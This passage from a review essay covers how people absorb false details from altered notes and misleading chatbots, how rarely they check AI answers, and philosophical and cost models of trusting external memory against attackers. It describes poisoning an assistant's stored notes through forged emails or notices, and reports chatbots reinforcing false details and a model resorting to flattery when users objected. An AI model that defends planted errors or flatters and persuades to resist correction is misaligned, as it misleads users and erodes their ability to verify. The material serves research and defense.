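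In both online experiments, people who said they had relied more on their memory during the test were less likely to type the added word. The notice did not change how much people said they relied on the file, but expecting to lose the list did. The notice may therefore work mainly by making people judge the file's contents more strictly, while expecting to lose the list may work mainly by strengthening their memory of it. If that is right, only stricter judgment can still help someone whose notes are already stored. But people answered these questions after the test, and catching a false word may have led some to conclude that they had been relying on memory.

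Every notice also identified the exact word the researchers had added, and participants saw it only minutes before the researchers added another. That is a much stronger warning than a general reminder that stored information can be wrong, yet 41% of people still typed the next false word.

### When a chatbot supplies the false detail

A text file can only display a false entry, but a chatbot can also discuss it, and may add details or respond to a user's doubts. Several experiments have tested whether such conversations make false memories more likely. They did not use notes that participants had stored, so they show how a misleading conversation can affect memory in general.

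In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading, while the other 50 went on without any questioning. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

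Fifty of these people answered the questions in an online survey. Another 50 answered them for what they believed was a police chatbot, which followed a fixed script. The last 50 answered the same questions from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to treat the false details as matching the evidence. When someone agreed that there was a camera where the car stopped, it replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle.

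Everyone then answered 25 follow-up questions about the video, and most returned to answer them again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people accepted:

| Before the follow-up questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

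On the same day, people who had talked with the commenting chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as people who were not questioned. A week later they accepted 1.8 times as many, mainly because the people who were not questioned had begun to make more mistakes of their own. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so a chat window alone seems to make little difference compared with the comments.

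In one exchange, the chatbot asked a witness about a robber with a tattoo, though neither robber had one. When the witness said they weren't sure there had been a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that the tattoo was easy to miss and only a few people had noticed it. The witness later reported having seen the tattoo. If the tenant questioned a tampered assistant, a similar reply could leave her more convinced of the false information than before.

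Chan and colleagues told their chatbot to reinforce false details, so their figures are better evidence about a deliberately misleading assistant than about one that makes ordinary mistakes, although they connect the results with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. The follow-up questions also could not fully separate memory from belief, because the researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory. Someone who trusted the supposed police records could give that answer without picturing a car.

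People who talked with the commenting chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who were not questioned. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. Someone misled by the chatbot would therefore have no general feeling of uncertainty that might make them suspect a problem.

#### False details among true ones

A tampered assistant would probably give mostly correct answers and an occasional false one. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Slip Through the Chat*, in which 180 people each read an article. Afterward, one group discussed the article with an honest chatbot and another with a chatbot that mixed false details into the conversation. A third group read an honest summary, a fourth read a misleading one, and a fifth had no chatbot or summary.

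Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a news report on the study, says that each group had 36 people and that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Participants then answered 15 questions about what had been in the article, ten on its real points and five on the false ones. Those who had talked with the misleading chatbot accepted more false points and remembered fewer real ones than any other group.

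It is less certain that the misleading summary increased false memories. The study's abstract reports an increase, but Hedrih writes that it was small enough to be chance. This comparison matters for assistants that answer in a sentence or two, because such answers are more like a summary than a discussion. The risk may be greatest when the user asks follow-up questions.

People who had talked with the misleading chatbot also became less confident in what they correctly remembered, unlike the witnesses to the robbery. The false details may have made them doubt the whole article. Such doubt could lead someone to check, but these participants could not reread the article during the test. Hedrih also points out that they had only one source and that its subject had no particular importance to them. The tenant has a second source, the old invoice, and a reason to care about the subject.

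Photographs are another external store that people can alter. An MIT Media Lab overview describes an experiment in which 200 people saw a set of images and, after a break, saw either the same images or altered versions. The strongest effect came from AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images, which led to 2.05 times as many false recollections as seeing the original images again. As with the word lists, people absorbed the changes even though they had seen the originals shortly before.

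Chatbots can also help people remember accurately. Dando and Adam (2025) built one that asks witnesses a series of brief questions soon after an event (*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*). People who had given it a first account remembered more when a person interviewed them later. Recalling something early tends to strengthen the memory, and a chatbot can prompt that recall as long as it does not supply the answers.

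Even an honest assistant can leave people unsure where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of an idea or sentence when they had used AI, especially if they had produced one of the two and the chatbot had produced the other.

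## How often people check AI answers

In surveys, most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but browsing records suggest they check only a small share of the answers they see. In an experiment where half of a chatbot's answers were wrong, people checked other sources no more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

### Clicks and other traces

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzes the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app log the pages they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches brought up an AI summary, a short answer at the top of the results with links to its sources. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there was none. They stopped browsing altogether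 after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The summaries probably don't account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%, because the searches that produce them tend to differ from those that don't. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit its site, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only want the number.

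The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew's researchers collected the summaries by running the same searches again in April, and recorded only the first three links in each. They would have missed a click on a fourth link, or on one that had changed since March. But even if the true figure were 3%, people would still not be clicking the links on nearly every visit.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of how often people check AI summaries. People may open a link to read more or to buy something, without comparing the page with the summary. They can also check without clicking, by reading the ordinary results further down the page or typing a second search. Browsing data also misses checks made offline, such as looking at an old invoice.

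Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) show in *The Decision to Verify* that counting clicks on cited links can miss much of the checking people do. They logged the pages that 199 people opened while answering six questions with a chatbot's help. About two-thirds of them consulted an ordinary web page at least once, but the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

Undergraduates in one study mostly left the references in AI answers alone, even when asked to judge the answers' accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of each answer, without mentioning the references. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Hovering often brings up a preview of the source, so it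 may count as a light check.

The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania had scored the references out of 20 for qualities such as timeliness, authority and accuracy, and the systems' averages ranged from 11.65 to 15.48. An answer can be right even when its references are bad, so high satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that the students were fooled. Twelve students are also too few to rank nine systems, and they had little personal reason to care about questions such as why leaves change color in the fall.

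### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The researchers came from Google, which sells AI products, and the Ad Council Research Institute. In one open question, they asked whether people check AI output, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 18% simply said no.

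Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. More may do so, since people answering an open question don't list everything they do. But some of the checking respondents described was reading the answer for grammar, tone or relevance, which would not reveal a false phone number.

The figures are lower when people are asked specifically about links. About a third say they always or often click through to the sources. In a 2026 Ipsos study, the share was one in four among ChatGPT users, though Ipsos did the study for UK publishers, who have an interest in showing that AI answers keep readers away from their sites.

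Some of the gap between surveys and browsing records arises because surveys measure the share of people who check, while browsing records measure the share of visits that include a click on a cited link. Suppose 100 people each see 20 AI summaries in a month, and 75 of them check one summary each. All 75 can truthfully say they sometimes check, but they have checked only 75 of the 2,000 summaries, or just under 4%. If most of them checked by running a new search, the share of visits with a click on a cited link could easily be 1%.

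The same reasoning doesn't work for people who say they click "often". If a third of people clicked through on even half the summaries they saw, the overall click rate would be about 17%. The surveys and the browsing data cover different people and products, so they needn't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests many people overestimate how often they click. They may be thinking only of the answers that mattered to them.

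### When the answer is wrong by design

Browsing records don't show which answers needed checking, so researchers have built assistants that deliberately give wrong answers to see what people do with them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open an AI assistant beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts.

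In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of about 14 points (the paper's abstract gives 15). Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

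When people opened the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. But they opened it for only about 53% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. The 42% figure is a better estimate of how often people followed a wrong answer when they were free to ignore the assistant, but the 80% figure is closer to the tenant's situation because she has already asked.

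People with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles than people with no limit, but they followed wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%).

Pay and feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were not simply more suspicious of all advice. Their discernment was better, with a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for participants without pay and feedback. These values are calculated from group rates as before, with right advice as the true items and wrong advice as the false ones.

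Shaw and Nave always combined the pay with the feedback, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. The feedback may well have been important, because it showed people that the assistant made mistakes. The tenant gets no feedback until she has dialed the number, and perhaps not even then if the stranger is convincing. She also can't work out that 555-0124 is wrong by reasoning, the way anyone can reject a 10-cent ball by adding up the prices.

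#### Film details

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined a task closer to looking up a fact. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from an AI model, which the researchers had picked because it answered nearly all of these questions wrongly. Participants didn't know which model it was. In the first experiment they questioned it live, and in the others they saw its recorded answers.

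Three of the experiments tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table gives the results of the experiment in which every question came with a reminder of these stakes. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
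|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to the AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. Some of these replaced an "I don't know", and others replaced answers that people would have got right on their own. Across the pooled groups with no money at stake, people were correct 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

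The money made people slightly more cautious. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and were right somewhat more often. When the advice appeared automatically in the last experiment, people declined to answer as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so these results are only indirect evidence about verification. Some participants had probably never seen some of the films, so they may have had no memory to compare with the advice. But admitting ignorance often leads people to check, and the tenant has less reason to look for the invoice once she has a number.

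### Who checks, and what prompts them

Yazan and colleagues come closest to observing ordinary checking, because their participants could use any source they liked. Each of the six questions came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted an ordinary web page for every question and 63 for none. For most people, then, whether they checked seems to have depended on habit rather than on the particular answer.

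People probably check less often than this in everyday use. In the study, the search button was always in view, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which would have removed some of the people least likely to check.

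#### Trust and difficulty

The strongest predictor of checking was how much people trusted chatbots in general. People with high trust were much less likely to visit another site. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the questions. Someone who had looked elsewhere and found a mistake in the chatbot's answer may have reported less trust as a result.

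Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used to check AI results but stopped as they came to trust them, which supports the idea that trust comes before people stop checking. Checking results for a while is a reasonable way to learn how often a system makes ordinary mistakes. But a long run of correct answers is not evidence that nobody has since altered an entry in its stored knowledge.

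People were also more likely to look at ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They rated difficulty after answering, so a conflict they had already found may again have influenced their ratings. Their sense of difficulty wasn't a very good guide, because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. It would help the tenant even less, because repeating a phone number she dictated herself must seem like one of the easiest things an assistant can do.

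#### Suspicion and stakes

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. The researchers point out that this could lead people to skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. A tamperer tries to produce that kind of error. Even when people feel doubt, they may not act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people worked with an assistant that inserted plausible false information into its replies. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs, and they tended to accept false information despite hesitating over it.

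People also say they check when the result matters, for example before sending something to a client, but don't bother when they are using AI for fun. Others skip checking because they turned to AI to save time, and one called it "an extra step". But it is hard to judge the stakes in advance. The tenant may think looking up a phone number is trivial, because the danger only becomes apparent when a stranger asks for her card details.

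#### The organization behind the assistant

Nobody yet knows whether people check an assistant's answers less when it comes from an organization they trust, though it seems plausible. The tenant might accept an answer from her landlord's question box because she assumes the landlord has approved its contents. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence on assistants of this kind, including those that companies offer to customers and hospitals to patients. They distinguish relying on an answer from verifying it and from skepticism, which means recognizing that it may need checking. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification, and studies of organizations' own assistants in real use were rare.

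In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The customer could have found the error by looking further, but we can't tell from a single case whether the airline's name discouraged the customer from doing so.

#### Choosing a second source

Checking an AI answer doesn't always make people more accurate. In Yazan's experiment, people who tended to consult other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall, but visiting ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking with another AI tool as an alternative.

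This advice goes further than their results support. When the first chatbot was wrong, neither consulting other AI tools nor reading ordinary web pages reliably predicted that a person would find the right answer. Consulting other AI tools clearly helped only when the first chatbot was right, presumably because the second one agreed with it. The researchers also chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results, so ordinary web pages would probably be more useful for most questions than they were in this study.

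Checking a second source helps detect tampering only if that source is unlikely to contain the same false item. A second assistant won't have the tenant's engineer on record unless she has copied her notes over from the first, and then it may have the same false number. Two chatbots that search the web may find the same planted page. The invoice is a better check because someone who altered the assistant's notes probably had no access to the tenant's paperwork.

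Some people check an answer by questioning the same chatbot again. In Yazan's experiment, people with high trust in chatbots were more likely to do this. It may have helped a little, since people who sent more messages were slightly more accurate overall. But only the chatbot's first answer was preset. Its later replies came from a live model that could search the web and correct the error. An assistant that rereads a false note can't correct itself this way, and may defend the error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which management consultants tried to expose mistakes in an AI model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

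### Whether accepting the answer is a mistake

People who accept an assistant's answers without checking may be behaving sensibly. If the assistant is usually right, checking every answer would waste a lot of time and find few errors. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational".

Their own figures support it. If the assistant is right for a share p of the puzzles, then people with access to it should solve, on average, this share of them:

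accuracy = 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

The two decimals in the formula are people's accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, and the formula gives a higher result whenever p is above about 0.36. So even an assistant that was wrong more often than right could have helped these people, partly because they ignored it about half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles. The calculation assumes that people would use a good assistant no more than a bad one, so it may well understate the benefit of a good one.

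MIT Media Lab describes a study in which a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but on average they became no better at doing the task without it.

Current systems are also wrong far less often than the assistants in these experiments. The chatbots built by Shaw and Nave and by Yazan and colleagues were wrong about half the time, and the one used by Marcoccia and colleagues was almost always wrong. The last two teams found that better models made too few mistakes for their experiments. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from an earlier collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so they had to write harder ones. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on all but the hardest.

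These experiments measure how often people accept a wrong answer, but not how often an assistant gives one, so they can't show how often people end up believing something false in daily life. Shaw similarly says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that his experiments are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

The high error rates may also have made participants more suspicious of the AI's answers, so people might accept a rare mistake even more readily. On the other hand, participants didn't know the researchers had arranged the errors, and they may have applied habits formed with more reliable assistants. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether access to AI reduces "I don't know" answers as much when its advice is usually right.

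An assistant's average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of tampering, because an attacker chooses which answer to change. An assistant that is right about 999 things out of 1,000 can still do the tenant serious harm if the one it gets wrong is the number someone changed, and she will have had good reason not to check it, because the other answers were correct. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a mistake could do.

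## When it is reasonable to rely on a store without checking

If errors are accidental, it makes sense to skip checks that would probably find nothing. This is harder to justify when an attacker may have chosen which entry to falsify. Philosophers came to this problem by asking whether a notebook can be part of a person's mind, and whether the risk of forgery means that it can't.

### Otto's notebook

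Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere to record what he learns, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers.

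They don't claim this for every written record. Otto's notebook is a clear case because it has four features:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers compare reading the notebook to remembering. If the comparison holds, verifying every entry would be as odd as verifying every memory, which suggests a reason not to check. But they are explaining what makes something a belief, not advising anyone to accept notes blindly.

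Suppose someone changes the entry to 51st Street in a good imitation of Otto's handwriting. Otto reads it, accepts it and walks to the wrong street. The forged entry has the first three features, so only the fourth, past endorsement, can exclude it from his beliefs. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a tampered entry, but they decline to give a general answer and aren't sure that past endorsement is necessary. Clark restated the conditions in *Memento's Revenge* (2010) and listed only availability, easy access and automatic endorsement. By that list, a good forgery would seem to become one of Otto's beliefs.

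The longer list wouldn't protect Otto either, because he can't tell from the page which entries he once endorsed. An assistant's notes fit the list even less well. If the assistant saved the heating engineer's number from an email that the tenant never read, she never endorsed the entry, even if the number was correct.

### The argument from sabotage

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that the danger of forgery separates notebooks from memory. The argument in Sterelny (2004), *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind*, runs roughly as follows:

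1. Notebooks, maps and other outside stores sit in a space that other people can reach, and some of those people gain by deceiving us.
2. To use such stores well, we therefore have to guard against deception.
3. Information inside the body needs no such guarding, because the body's parts have evolved to cooperate and to signal one another reliably.
4. So an outside store does not work as inner memory does, and is not part of the mind.

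Sterelny, quoted by Clark, says that perception operates "in an environment of active sabotage by other agents". For example, a cat crossing a lawn stops and looks hard even when the way seems clear. On this view, Otto should be wary too, because he has to use his eyes to read his notebook.

Outside stores can be sabotaged. Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, gives examples from animals. A spider's web works partly as a sense organ, since its threads carry information about the size and position of whatever has landed on it. Some jumping spiders exploit this by plucking another spider's web, making vibrations that draw a small spider into a full attack or bring a larger one out only to inspect.

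The claim that we must guard against deception is more open to dispute. Clark replies that people often don't. In experiments on change blindness, viewers attending to something else fail to notice large changes to a film scene. Clark attributes this to people treating the scene as a stable record that they needn't memorize. Such tricks are rare enough in daily life that the saved effort is worth the occasional mistake. If Otto doesn't worry about forgers, Clark suggests, "maybe that is because the channel is as secure as it needs to be". If he did discover tampering and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

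This explains well what counts as memory, but it is less helpful on whether Otto is wise to trust the notebook. His lack of worry is evidence of safety only if his habits have had time to adjust to the danger, and people have had little time to learn how often strangers tamper with an assistant's notes. Victims also learn nothing from a successful forgery unless they discover it.

Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, accepts that people need guards but argues that the guards may take no extra attention. If the brain works like a network in which all stored information influences every judgment, a person's general alertness to cheating would operate automatically whenever it was relevant. Otto could then keep accepting his notes without deliberate scrutiny and still hesitate over a suspicious one. This may happen with a clumsy forgery,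 but in the altered-file experiments most people accepted an added word within about a minute of typing the original list, so any automatic guard they had was weak.

The contrast between external stores and inner memory is also too sharp. In *Metacognition and Endorsement* (2012), Michaelian argues that memory needs monitoring too, because people partly reconstruct what they remember and mix information from several sources. In the abstract of *Is external memory memory?* (2012), he concludes that biological memory itself fails most of the conditions in Clark and Chalmers's list. If so, people do not normally accept their memories automatically, and they need some way of deciding what to accept from memory as well as from a notebook.

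### Feelings of knowing and feelings of doubt

*Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings* (Arango-Muñoz, 2013) calls the decision whether to accept an answer the endorsement problem. It comes after the selection problem, which is whether to search one's own memory or an outside source. The paper argues that people settle both by feelings that arise as the mind monitors its own memory. Someone asked for the capital of Spain may feel that she knows it before "Madrid" comes to mind, so she doesn't reach for her phone. Once an answer arrives, confidence or doubt helps her decide whether to accept it. For example, a person may recall that Sydney is the capital of Australia but reject that answer because it feels doubtful.

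Such feelings can prompt a check. *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions* (Arango-Muñoz, 2014) gives the example of looking again at something because of a feeling of visual uncertainty. But a forged entry may not produce any doubt. The feeling of knowing concerns whether an answer can be retrieved, and the tenant will certainly retrieve a number. Confidence comes after retrieval, but a near copy of the right number may feel familiar enough that the tenant doesn't doubt it.

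The tenant may not find it strange if the number doesn't feel familiar. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people who made little effort to learn something don't expect to recognize it, so they aren't alarmed when they don't. They cite research by Scoboria and colleagues in which people became more willing to believe that a childhood event had happened to them after learning that such events were common and often forgotten. The tenant can similarly reason that the number looks new because she stopped memorizing phone numbers.

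Otto does not face the endorsement problem with his own notebook because he accepts its contents automatically. Arango-Muñoz adds that Otto would face it with another device, such as a cell phone, unless he came to use the phone as often as the notebook. Something similar may have happened to the survey respondents who stopped checking AI results as they came to trust them.

### What a check is worth

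Whether it is reasonable to stop checking depends partly on how many entries are true. Michaelian adapts a formula from research on detecting lies. If a share t of the entries are true, and a person accepts a share a of the true ones and b of the false ones, then the share of accepted entries that are true is:

R = a·t / (a·t + b·(1 − t))

Suppose 98% of a store's entries are true. Someone who accepts everything will be right 98% of the time. Someone who accepts 95% of the true entries and only 20% of the false ones will be right about 99.6% of the time, but will also reject 5% of the true ones. If only half of the entries were true, the same scrutiny would raise accuracy from 50% to about 83%. Scrutiny therefore adds little accuracy when a store is already very reliable, and Michaelian concludes that automatic endorsement can be good enough to produce justified beliefs. Even then, a check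 may be worthwhile if it takes little effort.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A simple model can add their cost. The model and the numbers here are only an illustration, not estimates of real risks. Let q be the chance that an entry is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of checking. A check pays, on average, when:

q × d × L > c

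Suppose q = 0.02, d = 0.8 and c = $1, which might be the value of the minute it takes to find an old invoice. If a wrong number would waste $50 of the tenant's time, a check saves her 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80 on average. That is less than the check costs, so she does better not to check. If a wrong number could cost her $5,000, the same check saves $80 on average and is well worth the minute. Checking breaks even when the loss from a wrong number is $62.50.

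The model leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads her to reject a correct number, and it assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss. Still, it explains why ignoring most of the links in AI answers can be sensible while ignoring a few of them is careless. The important assumption is that q stays the same whatever she does. That is nearly true for typing errors, since typos don't become more frequent when she stops looking for them.

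### When the error comes from an attacker

An attacker may tamper more when people check less. Suppose that an attacker gains g if nobody notices the false entry and loses f if someone catches it. If users check a share x of the time, they catch the attacker with probability x × d. The attacker's average gain from each attempt is then:

(1 − x·d)·g − x·d·f

Tampering stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero, which happens when:

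x × d = g / (g + f)

With g = $100, f = $300 and d = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.25, so x is about 0.31. Users can therefore deter this attacker by checking just under a third of the time, provided that the attacker can't predict which entries they will check.

An anonymous attacker is much harder to deter. If nobody can identify the person who altered the tenant's notes, f may be close to zero, and the formula then requires x × d to equal 1. With d = 0.8, x would have to be 1.25, but it can't exceed 1. Even if users check every answer, the attacker succeeds once in five attempts, gains an average of $20 per attempt, and loses nothing when caught.

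Real attacks are not free, however. If each attempt costs the attacker k, the condition becomes x × d = (g − k) / (g + f). With f still at zero, a cost of $50 would lower the necessary checking rate to about 63%. Below $20, no checking rate would be enough. Making tampering difficult can therefore be more useful than threatening a punishment that will never reach the attacker. The model also fits Spurrett's prediction that manipulation will probably occur wherever the gains exceed the costs and the manipulator can find a way to do it.

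Another weakness of deterrence is that its success removes the reason to keep checking. With $5,000 at stake, checking is worth the tenant's time only while more than one entry in 4,000 is false. If widespread checking pushes tampering below that rate, each person would be better off stopping, and attackers would then have a reason to return. Checking also protects other people, but the person who checks spends all the time and effort.

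### Why a good record misleads

People usually estimate q from experience. If the tenant has looked up 200 facts and found no mistakes, she might conclude that the error rate is low. This is sound for accidental errors, because a store that was wrong 1.5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of giving 200 correct answers in a row. The true rate is therefore probably below 1.5%.

But the calculation works only if the next answer is like the previous 200. Spurrett imagines a community that lives by raiding ships that run aground on its coast. It distributes navigation charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks, where they show a clear passage. A captain could test such a chart on a hundred voyages and trust it more after each one, without learning anything about the one place where it is false. The tenant's 200 correct answers are likewise weak evidence about the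 one number that someone chose to falsify.

An attacker can also learn which falsehoods pass checks. Spurrett points out that organizations with research budgets can test many versions of a product on small groups of users and keep whatever works, perhaps faster than education or regulation can respond. An attacker who tests forgeries this way will tend to use the ones that checks miss, so a value of d measured on ordinary mistakes will be too high for these forgeries.

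The value of d falls further when the second source draws on the same corrupted material. Suppose a comparison catches 80% of errors when the second source is independent, but there is a 90% chance that the second source contains the same false entry. Then d is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For a possible loss of $500, checking an independent source would save $8 on average, while checking this one would save 80 cents, less than the dollar it costs. Even checking every answer against this source would not deter the attacker who stood to lose $300, because deterrence would require more than three checks per answer.

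Checking a stored answer against the source it came from can do more harm than wasting a minute. If the landlord's question box took a false number from a forged notice, a tenant who checks the notice will find the same number there. She may take the agreement as confirmation and feel safer about giving her card details than if she had not checked.

### Whether people could follow the model

People rely less on a tool when its faults are plain. Pereira and colleagues describe an experiment by Weis and Wiese in which participants could rotate a shape in their heads or use a knob to turn it on the screen. They used the knob less when it became less reliable, and also when the researchers led them to believe it was less reliable than it was. So people can respond to something like q, but a hidden forgery gives them no visible failure or warning to respond to.

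People may also watch a reliable machine less closely than they should, a tendency called automation complacency. In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system handled a third. The participants also had to catch the system's failures, and they caught far fewer when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. People who only had to watch the system did well, so divided attention seems to cause the problem. Someone using an assistant is nearly always busy with something else, such as getting the heating to work.

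People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. If checks on AI answers work similarly, the share of errors people catch (d) falls as the error rate (q) falls.

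Scanning a list of saved notes for anything odd is quite like searching a cluttered image, but comparing one phone number with the number on an invoice is not, because the tenant knows exactly what to look at. That check should work about as well for the first forged number in a thousand as for the tenth. Remembering to do it is harder, especially when, as in the chatbot experiment with live web search, people check wrong answers no more than right ones.

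### Guards that don't depend on the user

Even a perfectly attentive person could not check everything. If someone asks an assistant 40 questions a day and each answer takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 80 minutes. Some safeguards therefore have to be applied before an answer reaches the user.

Parsell suggests placing safeguards in the environment. Otto can recognize his own handwriting or write in code, and a phone's owner can set a password and keep copies elsewhere. Parsell concludes that such protection can make corruption "more or less impossible", but this is too optimistic for an assistant. Its notes all appear in the same typeface, so the owner has no handwriting to recognize. A password keeps strangers out of the account, but they can still send an email that the assistant reads on the owner's behalf. A backup made after a note is forged will preserve the forgery.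 Parsell also observes that checking up on a trusted friend can damage the friendship. Nobody is hurt when the tenant checks her assistant, so c is lower than it would be for her husband.

Sharing a store may itself offer some protection. According to Spurrett, Sterelny later argued that tampering with public resources, such as subway maps, is unlikely because many people use different copies at unpredictable times. The model partly supports this. If 50 tenants each have only a 4% chance of catching a false notice, and they check independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will catch it and can warn the rest. The assistant's private notes about one tenant lack this protection because they don't have many readers. Spurrett replies that sharing doesn't always help, since a ship may carry only one chart, and the owner of an app or a casino controls everything its users see.

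Institutions can change the other terms in the model. A landlord who limits who may add documents makes an attack harder, and one who records who added each document exposes the attacker to penalties. Those penalties also depend on how serious the harm is under the law. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as grave as interfering with the person. A court that agreed might punish forging entries in Otto's notebook more like injuring him than like damaging paper, though a harsher penalty would do little to deter an attacker whom nobody could find.

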